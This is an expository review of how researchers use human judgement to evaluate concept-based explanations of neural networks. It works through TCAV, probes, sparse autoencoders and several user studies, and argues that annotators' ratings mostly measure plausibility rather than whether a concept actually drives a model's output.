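# Human evaluation of whether learned concepts drive a model's outputs

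## What it means for a concept to drive an output

A concept-based explanation describes why a neural network produced an output, using concepts people already know. For example, stripes might explain why an image classifier labeled a photograph "zebra", and words of praise might explain why a language model rated a review as positive. Each concept usually comes with a score for how much it mattered. Methods for producing these explanations are part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Human evaluation of these methods involves showing people the explanations, or having people work with them, to find out whether the concepts actually influenced the output.

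The phrase "stripes had something to do with it" can mean at least four different things, and the meaning most readers take from it is the hardest to establish.

### Activations, concepts and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each class or for each possible next word. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. A list of m numbers defines a point in a space of m dimensions, so researchers talk about activation space and directions in it.

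A single activation often does not correspond to a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes single neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Most methods therefore look for a concept in a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations.

The same survey defines a concept broadly, as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, even if no human word fits it. Human evaluation needs a narrower definition. Here a concept is a property people can recognise (stripes, sarcasm, a medical sign) that is matched to a pattern in the network's internal activity, though the match can easily fail.

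Researchers train a probe to test whether a network's activations contain information about a concept. They run a few hundred or a few thousand labelled inputs through the network, store the activations at one layer, and fit a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts the label from those activations alone. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe predicts the label accurately on new inputs, the concept can be read from that layer.

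### Where the concepts come from

In the simplest method, people choose the concepts. An analyst studying stripes collects pictures of striped things. A small set can be enough. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to study the class "dumbbell", and found that the network relied on arms. The drawback is that this method misses concepts nobody thought to test.

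Discovery methods find candidate concepts first and leave people to interpret them afterwards. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut 50 pictures of a class into segments at three levels of detail, ran every segment through the network, grouped segments with similar activations and discarded the outliers. Each cluster is a candidate concept, which a person then inspects and identifies as, for instance, car wheels. Factorisation also finds candidate concepts. It approximates a large table of activations for many inputs by the product of two smaller tables, so that each input is represented as a mixture of a few recurring directions.

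A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a long list of features, nearly all of them zero on any given input. It approximates the activation vector h as h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength on that input. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 features for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The features are initially unlabeled, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal role in the model.

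Other researchers build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from the input (wing colour, beak shape) and then predicts the class from that list. Changing an entry in the list can change the class, which looks like the clearest case of a concept driving an output. But some newer variants let extra information pass alongside the named concepts, which recovers accuracy but makes the explanation less clear. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified, which seems right.

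These families overlap. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of bottleneck models, includes one that takes its 6,144 concepts from a sparse autoencoder and another that takes its concepts from clusters of image segments. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders both learn a set of directions in activation space and differ only in how they select them. If so, evaluations of both need to check whether moving along a direction changes the output and whether the direction matches the concept on its label.

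### Testing with concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method from Kim and colleagues, computes a score for a concept in five steps.

1. The analyst collects a set of inputs that show the concept and a set of random inputs, and records the activations of both sets at a chosen layer.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The vector at right angles to that surface, pointing to the concept's side and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector, v.
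3. For each input x of the class under study, one computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each activation rises. Its product with v is the sensitivity:

   S(x) = ∇g(a(x)) · v

   Here a(x) stands for the activations and g for the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score. S(x) is the rate at which the score climbs when the activations take a tiny step in the concept's direction.
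4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is above 0:

   TCAV = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs)

5. Since any set of images yields some vector, even a random one, the analyst repeats the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random inputs. A two-sided t-test then asks whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold (a Bonferroni correction) to allow for multiple tests.

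*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the last step a little differently, requiring the score to differ significantly from the scores that random concepts get. Either version of the test is useful. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the test. Some of the concepts that passed were expected, such as red for fire engines, and others were not, such as "female" for the class "apron". Kim and colleagues also checked the scores on captioned pictures for which they knew roughly what the network relied on.

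A TCAV score depends on the sign of S for each picture, not its size. If S is above 0 for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9, whether stripes change the zebra score a lot or very slightly. The 0.9 is therefore not the share of the zebra score that comes from stripes.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see what happens to the output. The sensitivity S is causal in a limited sense, because it is the rate at which the score changes under a very small intervention that pushes the activations along v. Larger interventions include steering, which adds a multiple of v to the activations, and ablation, which removes a concept's direction or feature from them. All of these measure something about v, but they measure the effect of stripes only if v is the direction of stripes.

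### A network with two numbers

Suppose the last hidden layer of an imaginary network has only two activations: h1, which rises with the amount of grass in the picture, and h2, which rises with the amount of striped texture. The zebra score is 3 × h1. The network therefore recognises zebras by the grass around them, and stripes have no effect on the score, although a probe could read the amount of striped texture perfectly from h2.

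The gradient of the score is (3, 0) for every picture. The true direction of stripes is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. So far the method gives the right answer. (In practice each retraining would tilt the vector a little to one side or the other, so that S came out slightly positive for all pictures in one run and slightly negative in the next. The TCAV scores would then jump between 1 and 0 and average about 0.5, which is how the t-test recognises a concept that does not matter.)

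Now suppose that the analyst's pictures of stripes are mostly pictures of zebras, and so have more grass in them than the random pictures. On average they are 0.6 higher on h1 and 0.8 higher on h2. A classifier trained to separate the two sets uses the grass as well as the stripes, so the learned vector tilts to (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity becomes 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8 for every zebra picture. The TCAV score is therefore 1, the highest possible, even though the network ignores stripes. The significance test does not catch this error, because drawing new random pictures does not remove the grass from the striped ones, and the vector tilts the same way in every run.

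Ablating the same vector leads to the same mistake. A zebra on grass might have activations of (1, 1) for grass and stripes, and a score of 3. Removing the true stripe direction changes the activations to (1, 0) and leaves the score at 3. Removing the learned direction changes them to (0.16, −0.12) and lowers the score to 0.48, because it also removes most of the grass activation. An analyst who painted out the stripes and left the grass alone would have seen no change in the score.

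Something like this happens in real networks. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, built a two-dimensional classifier to be insensitive to a concept, then varied the direction of unrelated noise in the data. The sensitivity reported by the standard method changed with the angle of the noise, because a classifier fitted to separate two groups cleanly tilts away from whatever blurs them. Their remedy is a vector that, for yes-or-no labels, is effectively the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. With this vector, the measured sensitivity stayed at zero throughout. It would not help the analyst with the grassy pictures, though, because the difference of averages there is exactly (0.6, 0.8). The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the same point, that this kind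 of vector points at a mixture of concepts when the labels go along with other concepts, and adds that the training examples should usually all come from a single class.

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested how far a probe's vector tilts toward features that merely correlate with its concept. For each of 148 object concepts, the study trained an ordinary probe on an image classifier, using 50 pictures that showed the object and 50 that did not. It then trained a second probe whose positive examples were pictures without the object that the first probe had wrongly accepted. The second probe for "horse", for example, was trained without any pictures of horses. When tested on pictures of the real objects, the second probes were still right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each concept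 also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" scored 0.44. The study covered only one layer of one network. More training examples might reduce the tilt, but they would not remove it where the correlation is in the photographs themselves. A probe's accuracy therefore does not guarantee that its vector captures the concept.

### Four claims

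Suppose an explanation reads "zebra, because of stripes". Somebody might mean any of these:

1. Stripes can be read from this network's activations.
2. There are stripes in this picture.
3. Stripes are relevant to the task of recognising zebras.
4. Stripes drive this network's zebra score: change them, hold the rest fixed, and the score changes.

In the network with two numbers, the first three are true of a typical zebra photograph and the fourth is false. Anyone who looks at the photograph can see stripes, and anyone who knows what a zebra is can confirm that stripes matter to the task. Neither observation involves the network, so annotators can approve of an explanation on these grounds without knowing whether stripes drive the network's output.

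A probe can read a concept from a model even when the model's task doesn't require that concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help, and then probed the models for tense. In one typical model the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors with which the models started. When a similar model started with random vectors and was trained on ordinary data, the probe's accuracy was only about 61%.

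A concept that a probe can read from a model doesn't necessarily drive the model's outputs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from what remained. Before deletion, a probe could detect whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label. Deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, the deletion lowered accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%. With the word visible, deleting detailed part-of-speech information lowered accuracy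 from 94% to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 56%.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the deletion method with two newer ones and found it imprecise. In two cases out of three, random deletions damaged the main task more than the targeted deletion did. This imprecision seems to cast more doubt on the large drops than on the result for phrase starts, because removing too much information cannot explain why a deletion had no effect. However, a linear method may leave non-linear traces behind, so the result for phrase starts applies to linearly readable information and perhaps only to that.

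*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a blunter illustration, looking only at trials where a language model had given the wrong answer. A probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of these trials, when chance was about 2%, so the layer usually contained the right answer even though the model did not use it.

Tiwari and colleagues took the question inside the probe. Their model had instructions to answer factual statements falsely with "True" or "False", and their probe read truth from its activations. They split the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each one lines up with the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to it. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. To ablate a set of features, the experimenters subtracted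 their contribution from the activations:

h̃ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

Ablating features high on both rankings flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe's direction as a whole does affect the model's behaviour, but the model did not use most of what the probe read.

The last and most natural confusion is between what is relevant to the task and what drives the model. When Ghorbani and colleagues applied their discovery method to basketball pictures, the top concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. Kim and colleagues found that when a model for grading diabetic eye disease predicted the mildest grade, it gave weight to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The model did often grade mild cases too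 high. A doctor who marked that explanation as wrong because it contradicts medical knowledge would have missed that it accurately described the model.

A concept can drive an output and still account for little of it. Even if stripes do drive a score, an explanation based on them may miss almost everything else that does. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score, which measures how much of the model's accuracy above chance one can recover from the concept scores alone. In their extreme example, the inputs are m independent coin flips and the model reports whether the number of heads is odd. All m flips together have a completeness of 1. Leaving out any one of them reduces completeness to 0, even though each remaining flip still drives the output, since changing its result always changes the answer.

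### Faithfulness, plausibility and the need for people

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. For the network with two numbers, "zebra, because of stripes" is plausible but unfaithful, whereas "zebra, because of grass" is faithful but will seem wrong to many people. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons that come with it. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the computation and will be wrong somewhere.

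Faithfulness concerns the model, but one reason to involve people in the evaluation is that a cluster of image segments or a feature of a sparse autoencoder explains nothing until somebody can tell what it shows. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) notes that models which learn concepts without labels leave this interpretation to their users. Ghorbani and colleagues asked about 30 participants to find the odd one out among six image segments. The participants were right 99% of the time with discovered concepts and 97% with concepts that humans had labelled. When asked to describe a discovered concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. These tests measure whether a concept is coherent and whether people can name it. The same study measured concepts' importance to the model without asking people, by removing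 concepts from the images. Without the top five concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

The other reason is that there is no known correct explanation to check against. People can label images to grade a classifier, but writing down the correct explanation for a real network's output would require already knowing how the network works. Pahde and colleagues note that true concept sensitivities are "commonly unavailable" for deep networks, so they constructed a case. They used artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak or the wings, and chose the other parts at random, so that a network could succeed only by using the defining part. With their corrected vectors, TCAV scores showed the strongest possible dependence on that part in two of the three networks for which they plotted results, while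 vectors from ordinary classifiers gave lower scores. In the third network, every kind of vector did equally well. Outside such constructed cases, researchers have often asked annotators whether an explanation is right. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this practice because, they argue, the answers measure plausibility.

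## The view that annotators can judge the link directly

Despite objections like Jacovi and Goldberg's, researchers still most often evaluate a concept-based explanation by asking people whether it is right. An annotator sees an input, the model's prediction and the concepts that a method has identified as reasons for that prediction. The annotator then judges whether the concepts explain the prediction, answering yes or no or giving a rating on a scale. Several people usually judge each example, and researchers report the majority answer or the average rating.

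### The case for asking

One advantage of asking annotators directly is that it is inexpensive. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, tested their explanations with 21 volunteers and 8 photographs. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, got 39 responses to an internal survey, each covering ten images. The volunteers needed no access to the model's activations. The method also works on the models people use, whereas results from artificial birds with one defining part apply only to networks trained on artificial birds.

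Annotators also catch errors that tests on the model alone would miss. In Gong and colleagues' survey, one of the three concepts used to explain a photograph of a foxglove was "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which nobody can see in a photograph. A number inside the model may be labelled with this phrase, and changing the number may change the output, but the number cannot be measuring what the label describes. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) asked crowd workers to flag faulty concepts in its image classifiers. Averaged over 11 datasets, the workers marked 4.8% of the concepts as not visual and 8.0% as nonsensical, and 10.2% contained words they did not know.

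Another argument for the practice is that people can check two things an explanation implies. If stripes drove a zebra score, some pattern in the network must correspond to stripes, and the picture must normally contain stripes. When people find no stripes, the explanation is doubtful whatever happened inside the network. Approval is weaker evidence than rejection, but a method whose explanations people keep rejecting is probably flawed.

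The argument is most convincing for concept bottleneck models, where the class score is a weighted sum of concept scores. Anyone can read off how much each concept score contributed, so annotators only have to judge whether the score labelled "yellow beak" measures yellow beaks, which they can do by looking at pictures. Most models are not built this way, so annotators have to judge the whole link between concept and output.

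### Latent Concept Attribution

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) is one of the fuller examples because it includes both ratings and an ablation. Its four-step method, Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), explains the predictions of language classifiers, such as whether a film review is positive.

1. The analyst runs the training data through the model and stores the activations for each word in its context, leaving out rare words and keeping at most 20 occurrences of the others. A clustering algorithm then groups similar activations, producing 400 clusters for sentiment and 600 for parts of speech. Each cluster counts as a concept. When the task is to classify whole sentences, the analyst also clusters the activations of a summary token, a special symbol added to every sentence, from which the model makes its prediction.
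2. For a new input, a method called integrated gradients scores how much each token contributed to the prediction. The analyst keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total.
3. A linear classifier assigns the activations of each of these tokens to one of the clusters.
4. ChatGPT receives the input and the contents of the cluster and describes in a few words what they have in common. It does not receive the prediction. When Yu and colleagues tried including it, ChatGPT explained how the input, the cluster and the label were related whether or not the label was right.

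For sentiment, the summary token gets the highest score in the last layer, so a rater sees the concept as five sentences drawn at random from a cluster of sentences, along with ChatGPT's description. For one positive review, ChatGPT described the sentences as praising different aspects of a film and its actors.

The raters answered five questions about each sample. The table gives the majority answers separately for samples the model got right and samples it got wrong.

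| Question, in short | Model right (28) | Model wrong (22) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there any relation between the input and the concept? | 28 yes, 0 no | 20 yes, 2 no | 0.35 |
| 2. Does the concept help you understand why the model made the prediction? | 27 helps, 1 neutral | 17 helps, 5 neutral | 0.41 |
| 3. Does the written explanation help you understand why? | 16 helps, 10 neutral, 2 hinders | 1 helps, 19 neutral, 2 hinders | 0.61 |
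| 4. Does the written explanation describe the concept accurately? | 17 yes, 11 no | 5 yes, 17 no | 0.47 |
| 5. Is the written explanation relevant to the task? | 17 yes, 11 no | 6 yes, 16 no | 0.80 |

Yu and colleagues report the size of their study inconsistently. In the main text, they give four annotators and 50 samples. In the appendix, they give 100 samples, and mention four annotators in one sentence and three in the next. The correct number of samples is almost certainly 50, because the answers to every question add up to 50. The figure of 100 probably belongs to a second study in the same paper, in which four annotators produced 400 annotations. The number of annotators per sample is also uncertain, since Yu and colleagues note that not everyone rated every sample.

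For this reason they calculated kappa between each rater and the majority answer and averaged the results. Each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, which probably makes agreement look better than a comparison between raters would. But when nearly all the answers are the same, as they are for question 1, kappa can be low even if raters mostly agree.

#### What question 1 measures

For question 1, the majority said yes for 48 of 50 samples, but these answers can only be about how the concept relates to the input. Although Yu and colleagues describe the question as evaluating whether LACOAT "attributes the correct concept to a given prediction", the instructions told raters to answer it "regardless of the prediction". Raters had to say whether they could see "any relation" between the original input and "the concept used by the model". That wording assumes that the model used the concept,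 which is what the evaluation needed to establish.

That test is also easy to pass. In the sentiment task, the input and everything in the cluster are sentences from film reviews, and a careful reader could find some relation between almost any two of them. Yu and colleagues report no control in which raters saw randomly chosen clusters, which would have shown how often they say yes anyway.

To test step 3, they held back a tenth of the clustered activations and had the linear classifier assign them to clusters. It chose the correct last-layer cluster 68% of the time for BERT on sentiment and 84% for BERT on parts of speech, and the correct cluster was nearly always among the top five. At these error rates, raters who could tell the right cluster from a close neighbour would probably have answered "no" more than twice in 50. The comparison is rough because the rated samples were different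 inputs.

#### What the other questions add

Question 2 comes closer to the link between concept and prediction, and its results are the best evidence in the study for asking people directly. The model was wrong in 22 of the 50 samples. These models make mistakes less than 7% of the time on sentiment and parts of speech, so the researchers must have looked for errors on purpose. The concept still helped in 17 of the 22, so the raters can't simply have been approving explanations for predictions they agreed with. In one example, BERT took a negative review for a positive one, and the cluster mixed praise with complaints, which lets a reader see how the mistake might have happened.

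But the annotators were reporting whether they felt they understood, and a concept can produce that feeling without having driven the output. In sentiment classification, they may feel they understand a "positive" prediction just because the cluster consists of positive sentences.

ChatGPT's descriptions did worse, helping in 16 of the 28 cases where the model was right and in 1 of the 22 where it was wrong. Yu and colleagues found that in the wrong cases ChatGPT had mostly reported no relationship between the sentences, which they say most annotators considered a hindrance. But in their table, the majority answer was "neutral" for 19 of the 22 and "hinders" for only 2. In answer to question 1, however, the annotators did see a relation between the input and the concept in 20 of these 22 cases, so either ChatGPT overlooked it or the annotators were generous about what counts as one.

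In the second study, four raters compared LACOAT with plain integrated gradients, which only highlights words, and with Cockatiel, another concept-based method. They scored each explanation from 1 to 3 for how useful it was in understanding the reason for the prediction. LACOAT's average score across raters matched or beat those of both other methods in 89% of samples. However, the raters saw LACOAT's explanations for three layers of the model and the others' for only one, so the result may reflect the amount of material shown as much as its accuracy.

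### The same method under ablation

Yu and colleagues tested separately whether the concepts affect predictions. For each input, they took the concept that LACOAT ranked highest and calculated c, the average activation vector of the training examples in that cluster. They subtracted it from h, the activations of the summary token in the last layer:

h̃ = h − c

The model, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), then made its prediction from h̃. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. Besides sentiment, the tasks were recognising toxic comments and judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference).

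| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels flipped | Flipped by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Inference | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the concepts play a crucial role in the model's decisions. The first two rows show that subtracting c matters, but it is less clear that they show anything about the particular concept a rater would see. For sentiment, 380 of the 400 clusters in RoBERTa's last layer draw more than 90% of their sentences from one class. For toxicity, 594 of 600 do. Subtracting the average of such a cluster is therefore close to subtracting the label itself.

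Suppose the summary token had only two activations. The first is how positive the review is, the second is how much the review discusses the acting, and the model predicts "positive" whenever the first is above 0. Reviews that praise the actors average (5, 1), and reviews that praise the plot average (5, −1). Subtracting the actor average from a review at (5.3, 1) leaves (0.3, 0), which is still positive, but subtracting it from one at (4.8, 1) leaves (−0.2, 0), which is negative. About half of the reviews in the actor cluster fall below its average on the first number, so about half of the labels flip, much as they did for sentiment and toxicity. Subtracting the plot average would flip the same reviews, because both averages have 5 as their first number. The experiment would therefore seem to confirm that praise for actors drives the prediction, although the model's prediction does not depend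 on acting.

Random vectors don't rule this out. RoBERTa's summary token has 768 activations, and a random direction in a space that large is almost at right angles to the directions the classifier uses. A stricter control would subtract the average of a different cluster from the same class. If that flipped far fewer labels than subtracting the original cluster's average, the particular concept would matter.

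Single-class clusters can't fully explain how often removing a concept flips a label. In the inference task, 328 of the 400 clusters also came almost entirely from one class, yet removing the top concept flipped under 9% of labels. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information in this task is spread over several concepts.

The researchers did not compare the ratings and the ablation sample by sample to see whether labels flipped more often where raters had approved of the concept. Such a comparison might have allowed the two results to support each other. However, the example explanations for the rating study come from BERT, while the ablation used RoBERTa, so the two may not concern the same model. There would also have been little to compare on question 1, which had 48 approvals and 2 rejections. Question 2, with 44 approvals and 6 rejections, would have been only slightly better.

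### What other studies ask

Other researchers word their questions differently, and the wording largely determines which claims the answers can support. The table groups the main questions by what an annotator can judge from the material on the screen.

| Study | What people judged | What the answer bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Which of the model's top-scoring images for a concept show it (groundability) | Whether the concept can be read from the model |
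| Kůr and colleagues | Whether a description fits the images that most activate a channel | Whether the concept can be read from the model |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether the input and the concept have any relation | Whether the concept is in the input |
| Gong and colleagues | Whether the concepts describe the image | Whether the concept is in the input |
| Kůr and colleagues | Whether the description identifies the highlighted areas | Whether the concept is in the input |
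| Yang and colleagues | Which images of a class a concept describes (factuality) | Whether the concept is relevant to the task |
| Gong and colleagues | Whether there is a clear causal relationship | Whether the concept is relevant to the task, despite the wording |
| Yu and colleagues; Kůr and colleagues | Whether the concept helps in understanding the prediction | How well people feel they understand |

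No entry in the last column concerns whether the concept drives the output. Raters for the text method ECO-Concept don't judge this either; they judge relevance to the task.

#### A question with the word "causal" in it

Gong and colleagues came closest to asking about causes directly. They turned an existing image encoder into a bottleneck model by expressing each image's representation as a weighted sum of named concepts. To find the concepts, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's representations, had language models describe the images that activated each feature, and had a language model grade the resulting phrases. Volunteers saw an image, the prediction and the top three concepts, and rated three statements from 1 to 5. The third was "There is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction".

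Taken literally, this is the right question, but the volunteers had no information about the model beyond its prediction and the explanation itself. They could judge little more than whether colourful feathers are a good reason to call a bird a lorikeet. Elsewhere in the paper, Gong and colleagues say the same item is about a causal link to "class labels", which is a different question. The study used only images that the model had classified correctly, so the prediction and the true label were always the same, and there is no way to tell from the ratings which of the two the volunteers had in mind.

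The concepts from the full method got higher ratings than concepts that a language model had written without seeing any images, except on food photographs, where the order was reversed. They also got higher ratings than concepts from a version of the method without the grading step. Gong and colleagues say that grading removes "non-causal concepts". However, the language model that does the grading receives only a list of phrases and the name of the task. It is instructed to favour features that distinguish the classes and to avoid shortcuts such as unrelated background. It therefore selects concepts that ought to matter, and volunteers who judge by the same standard will prefer them.

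If the encoder relies on backgrounds, the grading step may only hide this. The retained concepts reproduce the encoder's representations so well that accuracy without any task-specific training is practically unchanged, at 69.73% on average compared with 69.69%. Information about backgrounds has therefore presumably survived in the scores of concepts with other names. The volunteers would have had little chance of noticing, because the model used hundreds of concepts per image and they saw only three.

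#### Usefulness and visibility

Kůr and colleagues worked with VGG16, an older image classifier. Each of its channels is a group of activations that respond to the same visual pattern in different parts of an image. They used an existing method to pick the five channels most relevant to a prediction and to find the images for which each channel mattered most. GPT-4o then described each channel's pattern and explained how it related to the prediction. Volunteers could agree, disagree or say they were not sure. They agreed in 78% of cases that the description fitted a pattern in the example images, in 61% that it identified the highlighted areas of the original image, and in 65% that the explanation was useful for understanding the prediction.

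For the most relevant channel, 92% found the explanation useful, compared with 56% to 58% for the other four. A defender of direct judgement could argue that people might therefore be able to sense which concepts mattered. I would find this more convincing if agreement had kept falling from the second channel to the fifth, but it stayed flat. In the paper's example of a lizard that the network identified as an American chameleon, relevance fell from 21% for the second channel to 8% for the fifth. The top channel in that example was "lizards", which is easy to accept as a reason for the identification.

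Visibility seems to account for much of the rest. When volunteers had agreed that the pattern was there and that the description identified the highlighted areas, they also called the explanation useful 89% of the time. So people appear to judge usefulness largely from what they can see in the pictures, which is sensible, but their judgments are not independent evidence about the network.

#### Checking what a concept score measures

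Yang and colleagues' study comes closest to the favourable case described earlier, in which the model's arithmetic establishes the causal link and people check the labels. Their method, LaBo, uses GPT-3 to write descriptions of each class and turns them into short concepts. CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, scores how well each concept matches an image. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these concept scores, so the weights show how much each concept counts toward the class.

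For each of 11 datasets, crowd workers judged 100 concepts, the five with the largest weights in each of 20 classes. Three workers looked at each concept. They selected the images that it described from two sets, usually of ten images each:

- Factuality is the share selected from images of the class to which the concept belongs.
- Groundability is the share selected from the images to which CLIP gives the highest scores for the concept.

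Average groundability was only 14.1%. When workers saw CLIP's ten best-matching images for a concept, they typically thought that one or two showed it. Very low-resolution images in two datasets lowered the average somewhat. Yang and colleagues nonetheless describe the concepts as largely groundable, which is hard to reconcile with that number. Choosing concepts at random from GPT-3's output, instead of with LaBo's selection procedure, raised groundability to 22.5% and slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy. Asking people a narrow question about what a score measures therefore revealed a drawback of the selection procedure that accuracy alone would have hidden.

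Even if groundability were high, annotators could still be wrong, because a score that responds to grass can pick out the same zebra pictures as one that responds to stripes.

### Should matter and did matter

An annotator who judges a concept's relevance to the task is judging whether the concept should affect the model's output, not whether it did. The two answers are often the same for a good classifier, which is probably why the difference gets so little attention in these studies.

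LaBo provides an exception. For the class "horse" in a dataset of small photographs, one of the three concepts with the largest weights was "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which presumably came from the trucks in the same dataset. Workers judging factuality should correctly find no horses that fit this description, but the score with that label still contributes to the model's score for "horse". An explanation with low factuality can therefore accurately describe something odd in the model.

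The lizard example has a similar problem. The third most relevant channel, with 21% of the relevance, responded to green leaves and stems. A rater could reject these as a reason because they are not part of a lizard, or could accept GPT-4o's account that such lizards live among them. Neither answer would change how much the network relied on them. A rater could also make the opposite error and accept a concept the network did not use, such as stripes in the imaginary network that relied on grass.

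One way to avoid the confusion is to ask people only questions they can answer. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConEx*, which presents a method that finds concepts such as "yellow beak" and marks them in the image. Their 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates from the same class. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with Ghorbani and colleagues' discovery method and 34% with a third method called MCD. Participants also rated sets of ConEx's concepts on a ten-point scale, giving them 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit to the class. The researchers used separate tests to determine whether the concepts affected the model, hiding or revealing parts of images and measuring the change in the output.

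ConEx came first in both kinds of test, and Elisha and colleagues take this as support for the idea that faithful explanations are also easier to understand. The other two methods fit that idea less well. On the same kind of network, hiding MCD's top-ranked concepts lowered the model's score faster than hiding those from Ghorbani and colleagues' method, and revealing them raised it faster. Yet participants were much worse at matching MCD's concepts. MCD did better on the share of concepts that people found recognisable, though not significantly. Three methods are too few to settle much, but how easily people can match concepts is evidently different from how important those concepts are to the model.

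ConEx also favours concepts that should matter, because it keeps only those that cover enough of the object in the picture. This filter would tend to remove a background such as grass before anyone had checked whether the model used it, so it partly explains high ratings for fit to the class.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) was designed to separate the features a classifier uses from the features it should use. The study first used an image classifier's activations and weights to select the features that contributed most to its predictions for each class. Crowd workers then looked at highlighted example images and labelled each feature as core or spurious. A core feature is always part of the object, while a spurious one tends to appear with the object but does not belong to it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". Because the features were already known to contribute to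 the predictions, the workers only had to judge whether they should, and a spurious label was a finding about the classifier. In a survey asking whether an explanation is good, the same judgement would have counted against the explanation method.

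## The view that human judgement measures only how convincing an explanation is

Yu, Gong, Kůr and their colleagues all asked people whether an explanation was a good one. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept none of the answers as evidence of faithfulness. Their argument, part of an opinion piece about language systems, takes only a few lines. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Anyone who understood a model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation.
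2. People do need explanations, so they don't understand the model that well and cannot judge.
3. For similar reasons, people cannot supply correct explanations to use as labels.
4. Human judgement must therefore measure something else, namely plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to comparing explanations with reference answers written by people. Those answers describe what the model ought to have done, but a method should explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. They don't think expertise solves the problem either, since even experts tend to trust explanations too much.

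The argument concerns only judgements of an explanation's quality, though many later papers cite it more broadly. The same paper lists forward simulation among the tests of fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reproduces a model's decisions. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, without rating the explanation itself.

### Checking one claim about a model

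Judging an explanation often takes far less understanding than working out the answer without one, although the argument assumes it takes just as much. Few people can say at a glance which two primes multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right.

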